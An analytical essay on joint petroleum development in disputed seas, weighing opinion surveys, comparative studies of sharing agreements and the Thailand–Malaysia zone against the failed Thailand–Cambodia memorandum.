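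This study used another survey experiment in Japan to examine where the belief comes from. Telling people that their nation had historically owned a territory strengthened the belief. People who held it most firmly were much less likely to support bilateral negotiation, and the belief can lead people to support various contentious policies, including military action. *Historical Ownership and Territorial Disputes* (Fang and Li, 2019) also links long histories of ownership to worse disputes.

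These results suggest that the public should accept sharing more readily when the dispute is only about where to draw a line across open seabed. Legal rights to the continental shelf are fairly recent, and few people grow up with stories about it. People may be less willing to share an islet, or a stretch of sea that their government has taught them to regard as theirs. China claims "historic rights" in much of the South China Sea, and Asia Society's *Surveys Found Majority of Chinese Actually Supported South China Sea Arbitration* describes how schools and state media present such disputes as remnants of past humiliation by foreigners. That history could make people in China unwilling to share even the water.

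### Chinese opinion on compromise

In *Exploring China's "Maritime Consciousness"*, the international relations scholar Andrew Chubb reported the results of about 1,400 interviews in five large Chinese cities in March 2013. On the South China Sea, 57 percent supported compromise through negotiation and 35 percent opposed it, while 62 percent supported United Nations arbitration and 23 percent opposed it. The Japan Times (2014) took the survey as evidence against the common fear that the Chinese public was demanding force.

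Another result is less encouraging for joint development. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Chinese Public Opinion on the East China and South China Seas*, only two of the policies in the survey, sending troops and shelving the disputes, failed to win majority approval. Shelving was the government's official policy, and a joint development zone also shelves the question of title. Respondents may have been judging how well the government had carried out its policy, and someone who dislikes shelving a dispute might still accept a share of the gas. Even so, it would be a mistake to count all the support for "compromise" as support for sharing while leaving ownership open.

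The support for arbitration may not have reflected much willingness to give anything up either, since many people may have supported it because they expected a court to rule in China's favor. Chubb's respondents were on average more than 91 percent sure that China's claims were right. In a separate online survey of more than 2,000 people in 2015 and 2016, which Asia Society also describes, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that 60 percent supported arbitration. About the same proportion expected China to win a complete or partial victory, and only a fifth expected an even compromise.

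On the bargaining account, confidence in a claim should make it easier to leave the question of title open, because the claim keeps its value. But 87 percent of Chubb's respondents also believed that China's military could already "retake" the Diaoyu Islands, and 85 percent thought it would win in the South China Sea. People who expect an easy victory may see an equal split as a loss. Despite this confidence, most respondents thought that using force was not in China's interests.

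All of this predates the July 2016 ruling in which an arbitral tribunal rejected much of China's South China Sea claim, so the figures for arbitration in particular are a poor guide to opinion now. China Pulse's more recent *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026) reports responses to hypothetical proposals under which China would back down on claims against the Philippines. When Manila would reduce its military cooperation with the United States in return, more respondents supported negotiation than any other answer. These respondents were open to a concession in exchange for a strategic benefit, which a zone that divides only petroleum revenue does not offer.

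### From an answer to a political constraint

A government can change what its public will accept. Chubb told Asia Society that Chinese opinion on arbitration was always going to depend heavily on the government's position, and that propaganda could probably have persuaded most citizens to support arbitration. Television, which the state controls tightly, supplied 90 percent of his respondents' information on the disputes. If he is right, public hostility in China is a weaker excuse for refusing to share than officials might suggest, though a government that has spent years teaching people to feel humiliated may not be able to change their views quickly.

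Governments have less control over public opinion in the rival state. Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, studied how people perceive Chinese resolve in a crisis. His results suggest that people who already dislike a foreign state are more likely to notice its displays of resolve, which may harden their opposition to compromise. A patrol meant to strengthen one government's bargaining position could therefore make it harder for the other to sign a joint development agreement.

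Polls also give mild and strong preferences equal weight. In Tanaka's survey, the odds of opposing the rental were nearly three times as high among people with the most interest in foreign policy as among those with the least, after adjusting for age, income and other differences. The most interested people are probably also the most likely to write to a legislator or join a protest. So the 41 percent support for the rental might protect a minister less than the figure suggests, and even majority support might not be enough. Real agreements have met this kind of resistance, including a backlash in the Philippines against a 2005 seismic survey deal and a domestic fight in Thailand over a 2001 memorandum with Cambodia.

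## Comparisons across many agreements

Some governments have signed joint development agreements despite opposition at home, and researchers have compared agreements to study their causes and results. Meierding looked for militarized incidents, meaning threats, displays or uses of force between states, after rivals agreed to share petroleum. Xue's *Why Joint Development Agreements Fail* (2019) looked for what stalled projects had in common. O'Brien's *The Oil Blessing?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, estimated what makes two states likely to sign an agreement. Only Meierding measured militarized incidents, so the claim that sharing prevents conflict depends mostly on her evidence.

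### Five agreements between rivals

Meierding counted 45 agreements from 1958 to 2014 in which two governments promised to cooperate over oil or gas. She found none among three or more governments, even friendly ones, so there is no precedent for waters like those around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where several claims overlap.

Her 45 agreements include unitization as well as joint development, and most of the signatories were not rivals. She focused on signatories that were strategic rivals, meaning states that regard each other as competing and threatening enemies, and identified them using a handbook by William Thompson and David Dreyer. Strategic rivals signed five of the agreements: North and South Yemen (1988), Guinea-Bissau and Senegal (1993), Argentina and the United Kingdom (1995), Equatorial Guinea and Gabon (2004), and China and Japan (2008).

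Meierding concludes that rivals rarely agree to share petroleum. Rivals signed five of the 45 agreements, or 11 percent, but that is low only if they make up more than 11 percent of the pairs of states with petroleum to share. She does not report what percentage of those pairs are rivals, though it is plausible that rivals sign less often because they expect to be cheated.

None of the five pairs had a militarized incident over oil or gas while their agreement was in force. Meierding infers that such agreements deter confrontations, most likely because they discourage either state from exploiting a contested field alone.

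That explanation fits two of her cases poorly. The Falkland Islands government invited bids for oil exploration outside the shared area two weeks after Britain and Argentina signed, and China went on developing gas on its side of the median line after its agreement with Japan. In both cases one side went ahead alone and the other did not use force over the petroleum. Either the agreements discouraged the other side from using force without stopping the development itself, or something else prevented conflict.

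The agreements achieved little else. Only two led to joint development, and in both cases the governments reconciled before they signed or at the same time, so no pair that remained rivals developed oil or gas together. Even these two are weak examples of joint development. When Meierding wrote, companies in the zone between Guinea-Bissau and Senegal had got only as far as surveys and exploratory wells, and a single Yemeni state developed the Yemeni oil after unification.

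None of the five agreements needed approval from a legislature or included an enforceable penalty for breaking it. They resemble the non-binding offers in Kimbrough and Sheremeta's experiment, most of which failed to prevent a fight. The governments may have done better because they needed to keep dealing with each other, or because they never intended to fight over petroleum.

### Could the clean record be luck?

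Through 2016, the five agreements were in force for roughly 57 pair-years (one pair of states for one year each) without an incident over petroleum. If rivals without an agreement had a 5 percent chance of such an incident each year, the probability of none in 57 pair-years would be 0.95 to the 57th power, or about 5 percent, so this record would be fairly surprising unless the agreements helped. If the risk were only 2 percent a year, the same record would occur 32 percent of the time without any agreements.

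Guinea-Bissau and Senegal account for 23 of the 57 years, but Meierding considers their rivalry to have ended with their 1993 agreement, so their later peace is weak evidence about what an agreement does for states that are still rivals. The dataset of militarized incidents she cites also stops in 2010. The table shows how often chance alone would produce a clean record once these problems are taken into account.

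| Evidence counted | Pair-years | Chance of no incident at 5% annual risk | Chance of no incident at 2% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreements, through 2016 | 57 | 5% | 32% |
| Without Guinea-Bissau and Senegal, through 2016 | 34 | 17% | 50% |
| All five agreements, through 2010 | 39 | 14% | 45% |
| Without Guinea-Bissau and Senegal, through 2010 | 22 | 32% | 64% |

With both corrections, a clean record would not be surprising even at a 5 percent annual risk. The calculation also treats every year as independent, although one confrontation often leads to another. When incidents cluster, long quiet stretches are more common, so the probability of a clean record by luck is higher than calculated here. At a 2 percent annual risk, that probability falls to 5 percent only after about 149 pair-years without an incident.

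Nobody knows the actual risk for these pairs, but it was probably low for most. Meierding describes naval deployments connected with a gas dispute only for China and Japan. The other four rivalries were mainly about islands, a boundary or ideology. If two states have never had an incident over petroleum, the absence of one after they sign an agreement is weak evidence that it worked.

Counting only the years when an agreement is in force also makes it more likely that the record will show no conflict, because a government that expects a confrontation can withdraw first. Argentina withdrew in 2007, so no later confrontation with Britain could count against the agreement. Rivals may also still fight over other issues, as Meierding accepts. China and Japan had no further incidents around the gas fields, but they did have confrontations near the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands. If tension over gas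 moved to the islands, the overall risk of war may not have fallen.

Other lists of agreements include awkward cases, such as the 1971 understanding between Iran and Sharjah over Abu Musa, which is not one of the five. It shows that a sharing agreement can coincide with a military landing, although Iran's landing was not a fight over oil.

Xue also lists a 1967 project between Iran and Iraq, which fought a war from 1980 to 1988. The project may have lapsed long before the war, or Meierding may have had a good reason to leave it out. The entry needs checking because the same table mistakenly names Iraq instead of Iran as Sharjah's partner. But if a sixth pair of rivals signed an agreement and later fought a major war, the record would be much less reassuring. Meierding offers her full list on request but does not print it, so such differences are hard to resolve.

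### Do calmer states sign?

Suppose some pairs of rivals are restrained, with a 1 percent annual risk of an incident over petroleum, and others are belligerent, with a 5 percent risk. If all the restrained pairs sign agreements and no belligerent pairs do, the signatories will have one-fifth as many incidents per pair each year, even if the agreements have no effect. Over 57 pair-years, the restrained pairs would have a 56 percent chance of no incidents at all. This is selection bias, because the states that sign differ from the rest in a way that also affects whether they fight.

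Meierding does not compare her five pairs of claimants with similar pairs that had no agreement. Her main example of what can happen without one is China and Vietnam, which had confrontations over an oilfield in the 1990s and clashed again in 2014, after China placed an oil rig near the disputed Paracel Islands. Ships rammed each other and fired water cannon, and a Vietnamese fishing boat sank. But China and Vietnam are a prominent example because they clashed. A fair comparison would choose pairs without regard to whether they had fought, then match them on factors such as the size of the deposit, the length of the rivalry and the balance of naval power.

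O'Brien's data help show which states sign agreements, though he did not study force. The data cover 447 pairs of maritime neighbours from 1946 to 2016. For each year, he recorded whether the two states' claims overlapped, whether anyone had found oil or gas near the potential boundary, and whether they signed an agreement. The data exclude pairs that had already settled their whole boundary, and years in which a court or tribunal was considering the case.

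| Situation | Pair-years | Joint development agreements | Agreements per 100 pair-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dispute, no known petroleum | 10,244 | 5 | 0.05 |
| No dispute, known petroleum | 3,137 | 8 | 0.26 |
| Dispute, no known petroleum | 974 | 2 | 0.21 |
| Dispute and known petroleum | 1,391 | 14 | 1.01 |

Agreements are most common between states that have both a dispute and known petroleum, which are also the states with the most reason to fight over petroleum. Even among these pairs, agreements are rare, at about 1 percent a year. At that rate, fewer than one pair in five would sign within 20 years.

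O'Brien then used a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event while holding other measured differences constant. Known petroleum still raised the chance of an agreement about fivefold, from 0.26 to 1.26 percent a year for states in a dispute and from 0.05 to 0.26 percent for states without one.

Trade between the two states, similar voting in the UN General Assembly and shared democracy did not noticeably affect the chance of a joint development agreement. If mostly friendly states signed these agreements, at least one of these measures would probably have predicted them. Trade and shared democracy have some value as measures, since they did predict ordinary boundary treaties.

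This is weak evidence against selection bias. O'Brien had 240 pair-years with a boundary treaty but only 29 with a joint development agreement. His estimate for UN voting is close to zero, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a substantial effect in either direction. Trade and UN votes also may not reflect the changes that matter most. A new government that wants better relations might sign an agreement and avoid confrontations for that reason, long before its trade or voting changes much. Argentina's government restored diplomatic relations with Britain in 1990, five years before the two countries signed their agreement.

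Petroleum had a different effect on boundary treaties. Where claims did not overlap, known petroleum raised the chance of a treaty from 1.32 to 2.10 percent a year. O'Brien argues that governments want the legal certainty that oil companies need. Where states were in a dispute, the chance was 2.69 percent without known petroleum and 2.39 percent with it, a difference small enough to be noise. A discovery therefore seems to make states in an existing dispute more willing to share the seabed, but no more willing to agree on a boundary.

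Whether petroleum is discovered before or after a dispute begins may also matter. States were most likely to sign a joint development agreement, at 1.47 percent a year, when the discovery came first. When the dispute came first, the figure was 1.02 percent. O'Brien suggests that a recent discovery followed by a new dispute gets more attention from governments. Another possibility is that a dispute that began with petroleum is mainly about revenue, which is easier to divide than title. The difference is small and based on few agreements.

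### Petroleum can also start disputes

In O'Brien's data, two neighbours had a 1.11 percent chance of beginning a new maritime dispute in a given year if they knew of petroleum nearby, and a 0.53 percent chance if they did not. Many joint development agreements may therefore manage disputes that would not exist without the oil or gas.

In *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars*, Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015) compared armed conflicts between states since the Second World War with the distance of the states' oilfields from the border between them. Conflict was more likely when one state had oil close to the border. When both states had oil, conflict was more likely if one state's fields were much closer to the border than the other's.

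An attack is presumably more tempting when the other side has valuable oil within reach and the attacker has little of its own at risk. Equal shares in a joint zone would make the two sides' positions more alike, which might reduce that temptation. But this inference rests on the geography of oilfields that already belonged to one state or the other, not on cases where states agreed to share.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea may also have reduced conflict over the same period. O'Brien cites *Ruling the Sea* (Nemeth et al., 2014), which suggests that states that have ratified the convention are less likely to make new overlapping claims. That study covered a broader range of maritime disputes than O'Brien's. In some of O'Brien's models, pairs of states that had both ratified were more likely to sign boundary treaties or agree to go to court, but not noticeably more likely to create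 a joint zone. The convention came into force in 1994, and three of the five agreements between rivals came later. If incidents became rarer after 1994, the convention could be part of the reason.

### Why projects stall

In an article in *Contemporary Southeast Asia*, Xue asked why governments so often sign agreements that they never carry out. She compared 19 projects from 1958 to 2008 using qualitative comparative analysis, a method for samples too small for ordinary statistics. The researcher records whether each possible cause was present in each case and whether the outcome occurred. Cases with the same combination of causes share a row of a "truth table". The researcher can then look for a necessary cause, without which the outcome never occurs, or a sufficient one, with which it always occurs.

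Xue counted a project as a failure if the governments made no substantial progress within five years, or if either later cancelled it. She made an exception for events outside the signatories' control, such as East Timor's separation from Indonesia, which ended an agreement between Indonesia and Australia. Setting up detailed rules, signing contracts with companies or exploring counted as progress, even without production, so she classed the Japan–South Korea project as a success although the companies found no lucrative oil.

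Seven projects failed by this standard: Iran–Sharjah (1971), Thailand–Malaysia (1979), Vietnam–Cambodia (1982), Colombia–Jamaica (1993), Britain–Argentina (1995), Thailand–Cambodia (2001) and China–Japan (2008). Xue dropped Vietnam–Cambodia and Colombia–Jamaica from her main analysis, which left five failures and 12 successes.

| Possible cause | Present in the 5 failures she kept | Present in all 7 failures | Present in the 12 successes |
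|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening relations between the signatories | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Disagreement over the details of the project | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Low oil price | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Both states self-sufficient in energy | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Domestic opposition or lack of consensus | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Intervention by a third state | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Relations had worsened in all five failures that Xue kept in her analysis and in none of the successes. She concludes that worsening relations were both necessary and sufficient for failure.

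They look necessary only because she dropped the other two failures. Vietnam–Cambodia and Colombia–Jamaica both stalled although relations had not worsened, and each had the same combination of causes as at least one successful project. It is standard to remove such contradictions and interpret them separately. Xue explains that Vietnam and Cambodia mainly wanted to confirm who owned certain islands, and that Colombia and Jamaica put off their project without giving a reason. O'Brien suggests they did so because the area was not especially likely to contain commercial oil and Colombia mainly wanted an ally in its island disputes with other states.

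These two failures show that a project can fail while relations are fine, though it is reasonable to exclude them if the question is why serious petroleum projects fail. With them included, relations were worsening in five of seven failures, or 71 percent, which is below the 75 percent Xue requires before she treats such a result as reliable.

The evidence better supports the claim that worsening relations are sufficient for failure. All five projects in which relations between the signatories worsened failed, compared with two of the other 14. If worsening relations were unrelated to failure, the chance of all five being among the seven failures would be about 1 in 550.

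That calculation assumes that Xue judged relations without being influenced by the outcome, which is hard to do. She marked a cause as present if researchers or journalists had documented it, and they are more likely to look for a quarrel after a project collapses. Her results also depend heavily on how she divides cases, as with Malaysia and Thailand. She counts their 1979 agreement as a failure, after quarrels over a Malaysian map and fishing rights, and their 1990 agreement as a separate success. O'Brien counts a single project that the two governments eventually carried out. By his count, worsening relations may have delayed the project but did not end it.

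Cause and effect are also hard to separate. In four of the five failures, the signatories disagreed over the boundary or territory that the agreement was supposed to set aside, so the dispute may have been part of the failure rather than an outside cause. The exception is the agreement between Thailand and Cambodia, whose failure Xue attributes to a dispute over the two countries' land border.

Xue says that her other five causes do not correlate with failure, but her table does not fully support this. All three projects in which governments disagreed over the details failed. Relations had also worsened in those three cases, so the sample cannot show which problem mattered more. The result for oil prices is more convincing. Prices were low for nine of the 12 successes, so a weak market does not seem to stop governments from getting started, though it may well delay production.

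### Which zones governments carry out

O'Brien lists 27 zones, including several that Xue leaves out, and could establish what happened to 23 of the 27. Governments carried out 15 of those 23, or 65 percent, but at least three of the 15 started more than ten years late. In some cases "carried out" means only that the states were ready to license drilling, so fewer than 15 zones have produced petroleum.

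States carried out a smaller share of joint development zones where they had publicly clashed over their claims. They carried out six of the 11 such zones whose outcome is clear, compared with seven of eight where claims overlapped but neither government was pressing them in public. A gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the difference is real, joint development is more likely to be carried out when the claimants are already keeping their dispute quiet.

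Zones do not always postpone a final boundary, as the bargaining account would predict. In 11 of the 27 cases, the states created a zone and a boundary at about the same time, and O'Brien thinks the zone probably helped them agree. A government that thought a proposed boundary gave it too little seabed could accept that line in return for a share of the petroleum on the other side. These agreements are useful evidence about how to settle a boundary, but weaker evidence about whether states can share resources peacefully while the boundary remains unsettled.

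Courts have a better record of producing boundaries than joint development does. O'Brien counts 28 completed cases since the Second World War in which both states consented to a binding decision, and 25 of them led to at least a partial settlement that both sides accepted. Selection bias also affects this comparison, because states that agree to let a court decide have already accepted that they might lose.

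The three studies broadly agree about joint petroleum development between rivals. Meierding found it only where rivals had reconciled, and Xue found that projects failed whenever relations worsened. O'Brien found that zones created largely to build confidence between claimants did not build it, and he gives the same two examples, Britain–Argentina and China–Japan. These findings are evidence against the functionalist hope that sharing gas will make hostile states friendly.

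The three studies share some cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. Britain–Argentina and China–Japan appear in all three, and each author treats both as failed projects. Guinea-Bissau–Senegal is on O'Brien's list but not Xue's, and Equatorial Guinea–Gabon is on neither.

Those two shared cases also count in favor of joint development in Meierding's study, because neither pair of claimants had an incident over petroleum while its agreement was in force. The bargaining account predicts this, but there would also be no incidents if the governments had no wish to fight over petroleum anyway. A researcher cannot distinguish these explanations by counting agreements, without knowing what each government was prepared to do before it signed.

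## The Gulf of Thailand: one zone that works and one that was never created

Thailand disputes one part of the Gulf of Thailand with Malaysia and another with Cambodia. It has shared gas with Malaysia since 2005, and in September 2026 the companies involved signed a new 35-year contract. In 2001 Thailand and Cambodia signed a memorandum about sharing, but they never created a zone. Thailand ended the memorandum in May 2026, after two rounds of fighting on the countries' land border. Both cases involve Thailand, the same gulf and the same resource, so fewer factors can explain the different outcomes than in a comparison across many agreements. There are also good accounts of what Malaysia and Thailand did before they signed.

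### How Malaysia and Thailand came to share

The overlap with Malaysia exists because of Ko Losin, a Thai islet 39 nautical miles offshore that rises 1.5 metres above the sea at high tide. Davenport, Townsend-Gault and colleagues (2011), in *Conference on Joint Development and the South China Sea*, explain that Thailand measured its continental shelf from the islet, to Malaysia's disadvantage. In the 1970s it was unclear how much seabed a state could claim from such a small feature, so both governments had a respectable legal case.

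*40 Years of Shared Prosperity*, an anniversary history by the Malaysia-Thailand Joint Authority, which runs the zone, recounts that Esso's Malaysian company found gas in 1971 in what became the overlap. Texas Pacific, which held a Thai concession, drilled there in 1976. A race to drain the gas seemed about to start, but Thailand refused to let Triton, another concession holder, drill while the boundary was unsettled, and in 1978 both governments agreed to suspend all exploration in the overlap.

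They did this before they had agreed to share anything. The suspension removed the most likely trigger for a confrontation, and neither Davenport and colleagues nor the Joint Authority reports any threat or use of force. So the zone does not explain the calm of 1978. It may have helped preserve the calm since then, because a government that knows there is gas under the water will find it hard to keep its companies waiting for years with no prospect of income.

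By mid-1978 the boundary talks had stalled. Ghazali Shafie, Malaysia's home affairs minister, went to Bangkok and asked the Thai prime minister, Kriangsak Chomanan, why the two countries did not "drink from the same well". Kriangsak gave him a pencil and paper, and Ghazali wrote down a plan for an authority that the two countries would own equally. By his account, the Thai cabinet approved it that night. Ghazali told the story decades later and may have embellished it, but the memorandum that the two prime ministers signed on 21 February 1979 does include the equal shares.

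The memorandum, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *CIL Selected Documents on Joint Development and the South China Sea* (2011), creates a joint authority for 50 years, splits all costs and benefits equally, and commits both governments to keep negotiating the boundary. If they agree on one, they wind up the authority and divide its assets equally. If they still have no boundary after 50 years, the arrangement continues. Because it has no fixed end date, neither government can plan to cheat just before it expires, and neither loses anything by leaving the boundary unsettled.

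### Why the gas took 26 years

The first gas came in 2005, 26 years after the memorandum. The governments took 11 years to agree on how the joint authority would work and another four to sign contracts with companies. The companies then took 11 years to produce gas.

Ghazali and Kriangsak settled on equal shares in their first conversation about the idea, and the officials who followed them argued about licences and control. The first delay was therefore probably not the holding out for a larger share that Fearon's theory would suggest.

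The memorandum caused part of the trouble because it left existing concessions valid. Texas Pacific and Triton held Thai concessions in the overlap, under which they would pay Thailand royalties and taxes. Malaysia wanted them to switch to the production sharing contracts it used, under which a company recovers its costs from output and divides the rest with the resource owner. Seven years after the memorandum, both companies still refused joint operations and insisted that Thailand honour the concessions it had granted.

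The form of contract also affected who would be in charge, because under production sharing the joint authority could sign contracts, approve budgets and supervise the work. Thailand had rarely set up a body outside the direct control of a ministry and was wary of giving one so much power. The two governments also had to pass identical laws that took effect on the same day, which they did in January 1991.

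They solved the licence problem by giving the holders of the earlier licences half. Triton kept 50 percent of Block A-18, in the middle of the zone, and Petronas, Malaysia's national oil company, took the other 50 percent. In the remaining blocks, Petronas shared equally with PTTEP, a Thai state company that had taken over Texas Pacific's concession. The companies signed in April 1994. Licensing drillers in disputed water, which governments may think strengthens their claims, in this case also created private rights that took years to accommodate.

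Xue blames the delay on quarrels that included the two countries' fishing disputes in the 1980s. Officials who took part in the talks insist that relations were excellent, though they were speaking for an anniversary book. The talks continued despite the disputes.

After 1994 the expected start of production was repeatedly pushed back. *Malay-Thai JDA seen as mainstay for Thailand natural gas supply* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1997) put it in late 1999. A year later, *Thai-Malay supply agreement to spur gas infrastructure development in region* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1998) put it in early 2001. By then the companies had found gas, and the remaining questions were where it would come ashore and who would buy it.

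The 1998 plan was to run a pipeline to Songkhla in southern Thailand, process the gas there, and send some of it overland to Malaysia. The two national oil companies would split the $825 million cost equally. The plan avoided the common deadlock over where to bring gas ashore, because Thailand got the plant and Malaysia got a supply. But southern Thailand could not yet use much gas, so Malaysia would take most of it at first and the two countries would even out their shares later. According to a senior official at the joint authority, the supply deal won approval only because Petronas agreed to this arrangement.

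The two countries could therefore share a field's gas equally over its life without taking equal shares every year. Thailand had to believe that Malaysia would let it catch up. States that expected to be cheated would probably have refused such a deal, or insisted on leaving the gas in the ground until both could use it.

### Sharing police, customs and tax

Two governments that claim the same seabed can each claim the right to police and tax activity there. The 1979 memorandum divided criminal jurisdiction along a line across the zone, with Malaysia responsible for the south-east and Thailand for the north-west. It states that the line is not a boundary and does not affect either country's rights to the seabed.

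The memorandum's coordinates put about 51 percent of the zone on the Thai side of this line and 49 percent on the Malaysian side. So the two governments could agree on a fair line through the disputed area within a year of failing to agree on a boundary, but neither would give up its claim to the other half. A boundary would also have divided the gas unevenly if one side turned out to have the better fields. The bargaining account predicts this behaviour when governments care more about title than about income, or when they do not yet know where the income will come from.

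The *1990 Agreement* between Malaysia and Thailand, in the Centre for International Law's text, applies both countries' customs laws in the zone and has each country collect half of its normal duty. If Malaysia charges 10 percent on an item and Thailand charges 20 percent, the importer pays 5 percent to Malaysia and 10 percent to Thailand, for a total of 15 percent, the average of the two rates. Approved equipment for the gas fields is duty-free. Both governments keep the right to tax imports, so neither has to accept that the other's law alone governs the zone.

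If something is a customs offence in only one of the countries, that country may prosecute. If it is an offence in both, the country whose officers make the first arrest or seizure takes the case. If both act at the same time, the two customs services consult. A first-arrest rule could encourage patrols to race each other, but a smuggling case gives them little reason to risk a confrontation.

Each government appoints a co-chairman and, initially, six other members to the joint authority. The co-chairmen decide together, so either can block a decision, and contracts also need both governments' approval. If the governments disagree about the agreement itself, they negotiate. After three months, either can refer the matter to the two prime ministers, who decide how to settle it.

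No court or arbitrator can force either government to comply, though companies can take the Joint Authority to arbitration over their contracts. Even so, the governments have kept their promises to each other for decades. In a book for its fortieth anniversary, the Joint Authority wrote that it had never sent a dispute to the prime ministers. An anniversary book is weak evidence of how satisfied everyone was, but the Authority is unlikely to have invented a claim that officials in two capitals could easily contradict.

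### Where 100 dollars of gas goes

Suppose companies sell $100 worth of gas from the zone and their costs use up the full allowance in the 1990 agreement.

They first pay the joint authority a royalty of 10 percent, or 10 dollars, and keep 50 dollars to cover their costs. They split the remaining 40 dollars of profit equally with the authority, 20 dollars each. They also pay, out of their own money, a research levy of half a percent of the 70 dollars they have received, or 35 cents.

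The Thai law that established the authority, available through the Asia Pacific Energy Portal, requires it to pay each government a royalty of 5 percent of gross production, or 5 dollars. The governments also share the authority's 20 dollars of profit equally, so each receives 15 dollars in all, minus half of the authority's running costs.

Income tax adds a little more in later years. The rate is zero for the first eight years of production, 10 percent for the next seven and 20 percent after that. Each government collects half of the tax. If differences in their tax rules would give one government more than the other, the authority adjusts its payments so that they share the excess equally.

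| Dollars from each 100 of gas sold | Years 1–8 | Years 9–15 | From year 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian treasury | 15.00 | 15.98 | 16.97 |
| Thai treasury | 15.00 | 15.98 | 16.97 |
| Research fund | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Companies, to cover costs | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Companies, profit after levy and tax | 19.65 | 17.69 | 15.72 |

These figures are rounded. They ignore the authority's running costs and assume that the companies pay tax on their profit after the research levy.

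How much each government receives depends on costs. The 1990 text sets aside 50 percent for them, but the authority describes the allowance as "up to" 50 percent. On that reading, if costs come to 30 dollars, the profit rises to 60 dollars and each treasury receives 20 dollars before tax. Each government gains 25 cents for every dollar the companies save, so both want the authority to audit costs closely, and neither gains at the other's expense.

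Actual payments may be higher. Wood Mackenzie's *Malaysia/Thailand JDA upstream fiscal summary* lists a supplementary payment on the companies' profit that is not in the 1990 text. The joint authority can also change the cost allowance and the profit split in new contracts if both governments approve. The two countries also receive some of the companies' profit through their national oil companies.

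By 2019 the joint authority had paid each government about $5 billion, or roughly $350 million a year since production began. Because the payments are equal, they do little to change the balance of power between the two governments. However, this also means the zone provides no evidence on whether sharing can survive when one partner gains much more than the other.

### A contract to 2060

Offshore Engineer's *Petronas, PTTEP Get Approvals for New Gas Block Sharing Contract* (2026) reports that subsidiaries of Petronas and PTTEP now have a 35-year contract for Block A-18-01, which combines the old Block A-18 with an adjacent exploration area. The contract runs from 1 January 2026 and replaces one that would have expired in April 2029. The whole zone covers about 7,250 square kilometres and can produce about 700 million cubic feet of gas a day, which Malaysia and Thailand share equally. Malaysia's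 economy minister wants a similar contract for the other block next, according to CNA (2026).

The new contract lasts until the end of 2060, but the 1979 memorandum's 50-year term ends in October 2029. Under the 1990 agreement, no contract may outlast the agreement itself, which normally remains in force only as long as the memorandum does. The contract therefore seems to rely on the clause that continues the arrangement if the boundary is still unsettled by then. The provisional arrangement is now 47 years old and more or less permanent, and neither government can be expecting to settle the boundary soon or be very worried about leaving it open.

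This is a failure if a zone is meant to lead to a boundary, but it looks better if the purpose is to prevent conflict. Either side could have used the approach of 2029 to reopen the terms, but they renewed the contract for the middle block more than two years before the old one ran out.

### The memorandum with Cambodia

Thailand's overlap with Cambodia covers about 26,000 square kilometres, more than three times the area of the Malaysian zone. Asian Oil and Gas' *Cambodia Starts UN Process to Resolve Maritime Dispute with Thailand* (2026) estimates that it holds nearly 12 trillion cubic feet of gas, worth about $300 billion together with the oil. This estimate is rough because the area has had no production. But the Malaysian zone had about 10 trillion cubic feet of confirmed reserves in 1998, so the Cambodian overlap may well hold enough gas to be worth sharing.

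Ministers from the two countries signed a memorandum in Phnom Penh on 18 June 2001, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *A Cebu Summit Thaw*. They agreed to negotiate a boundary in the northern 10,000 square kilometres of the overlap and joint development in the southern 16,000. The most important condition, described in the Centre for International Law's *Overlapping Maritime Claims in the Gulf of Thailand*, was that the governments intended to conclude both agreements simultaneously, as "an indivisible package".

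In 1979 Malaysia and Thailand agreed to share the gas first and keep talking about the boundary. Thailand and Cambodia had to agree on both sharing the gas and the boundary in the north before they could share any. If, in any decade, they had a 50% chance of agreeing on how to share and an independent 20% chance of agreeing on the boundary, they would have only a 10% chance of agreeing on both.

Thailand accepted this awkward arrangement because it feared that sharing the northern area would make Cambodia's claim there look legitimate. According to Davenport and colleagues, Cambodia based that claim on a 1907 treaty about the land boundary between Siam and French Indochina, and they consider the claim "arguably dubious". A without-prejudice clause is supposed to remove Thailand's fear, but evidently Thailand did not think one would be enough. The package also prevented Cambodia from collecting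 revenue in the south for decades while keeping its northern claim alive.

The northern claim was also harder to defend in Thai politics than a dispute about Ko Losin, which is little more than a rock. Thai critics argued that the country could lose territory because of the memorandum, and much of the worry was about Koh Kut, a Thai island in the gulf. In the Bangkok Post's *MoU on territorial dispute with Cambodia clarified*, the foreign minister, Maris Sangiampongsa, stresses that the island was not part of the talks. A joint committee was meant to meet regularly, but political tensions kept interrupting its work, and the two sides disagreed about how to extract the gas.

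In 2025 Thailand and Cambodia fought twice along their 817-kilometre land border. Nearly 150 people died and hundreds of thousands had to leave their homes. A ceasefire began in late December, and in the election campaign that followed, Anutin Charnvirakul promised to cancel the memorandum. His cabinet did so on 5 May 2026. Cambodia had reaffirmed its commitment to the memorandum a month earlier, according to the Cambodian state news agency AKP's report *Cambodia Reaffirms Commitment to 2001 Maritime Agreement Amid Thai Withdrawal Consideration* (2026).

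Cambodia responded on 2 June by starting compulsory conciliation under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In this procedure, which Australia and Timor-Leste had used earlier, a panel of experts examines a dispute and recommends a solution that neither government has to accept. Cambodia named two conciliators, a Danish diplomat and a French academic. Thailand then had 21 days to name two of its own, after which the four would choose a chair. Anutin told reporters on the day of the filing that he had not known about it and that Thailand had not decided when it would proceed.

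### Why the two cases turned out differently

Anutin does not object to joint development in general. On 14 September 2026, four months after his cabinet ended the Cambodian memorandum, he watched officials sign the new contract with Malaysia in Bangkok (VietnamPlus, 2026). His energy minister praised the Malaysian zone as a model of cooperation based on trust. Thai law, Thai attitudes to sharing seabed and Anutin's own views therefore cannot explain why Thailand kept one arrangement and abandoned the other.

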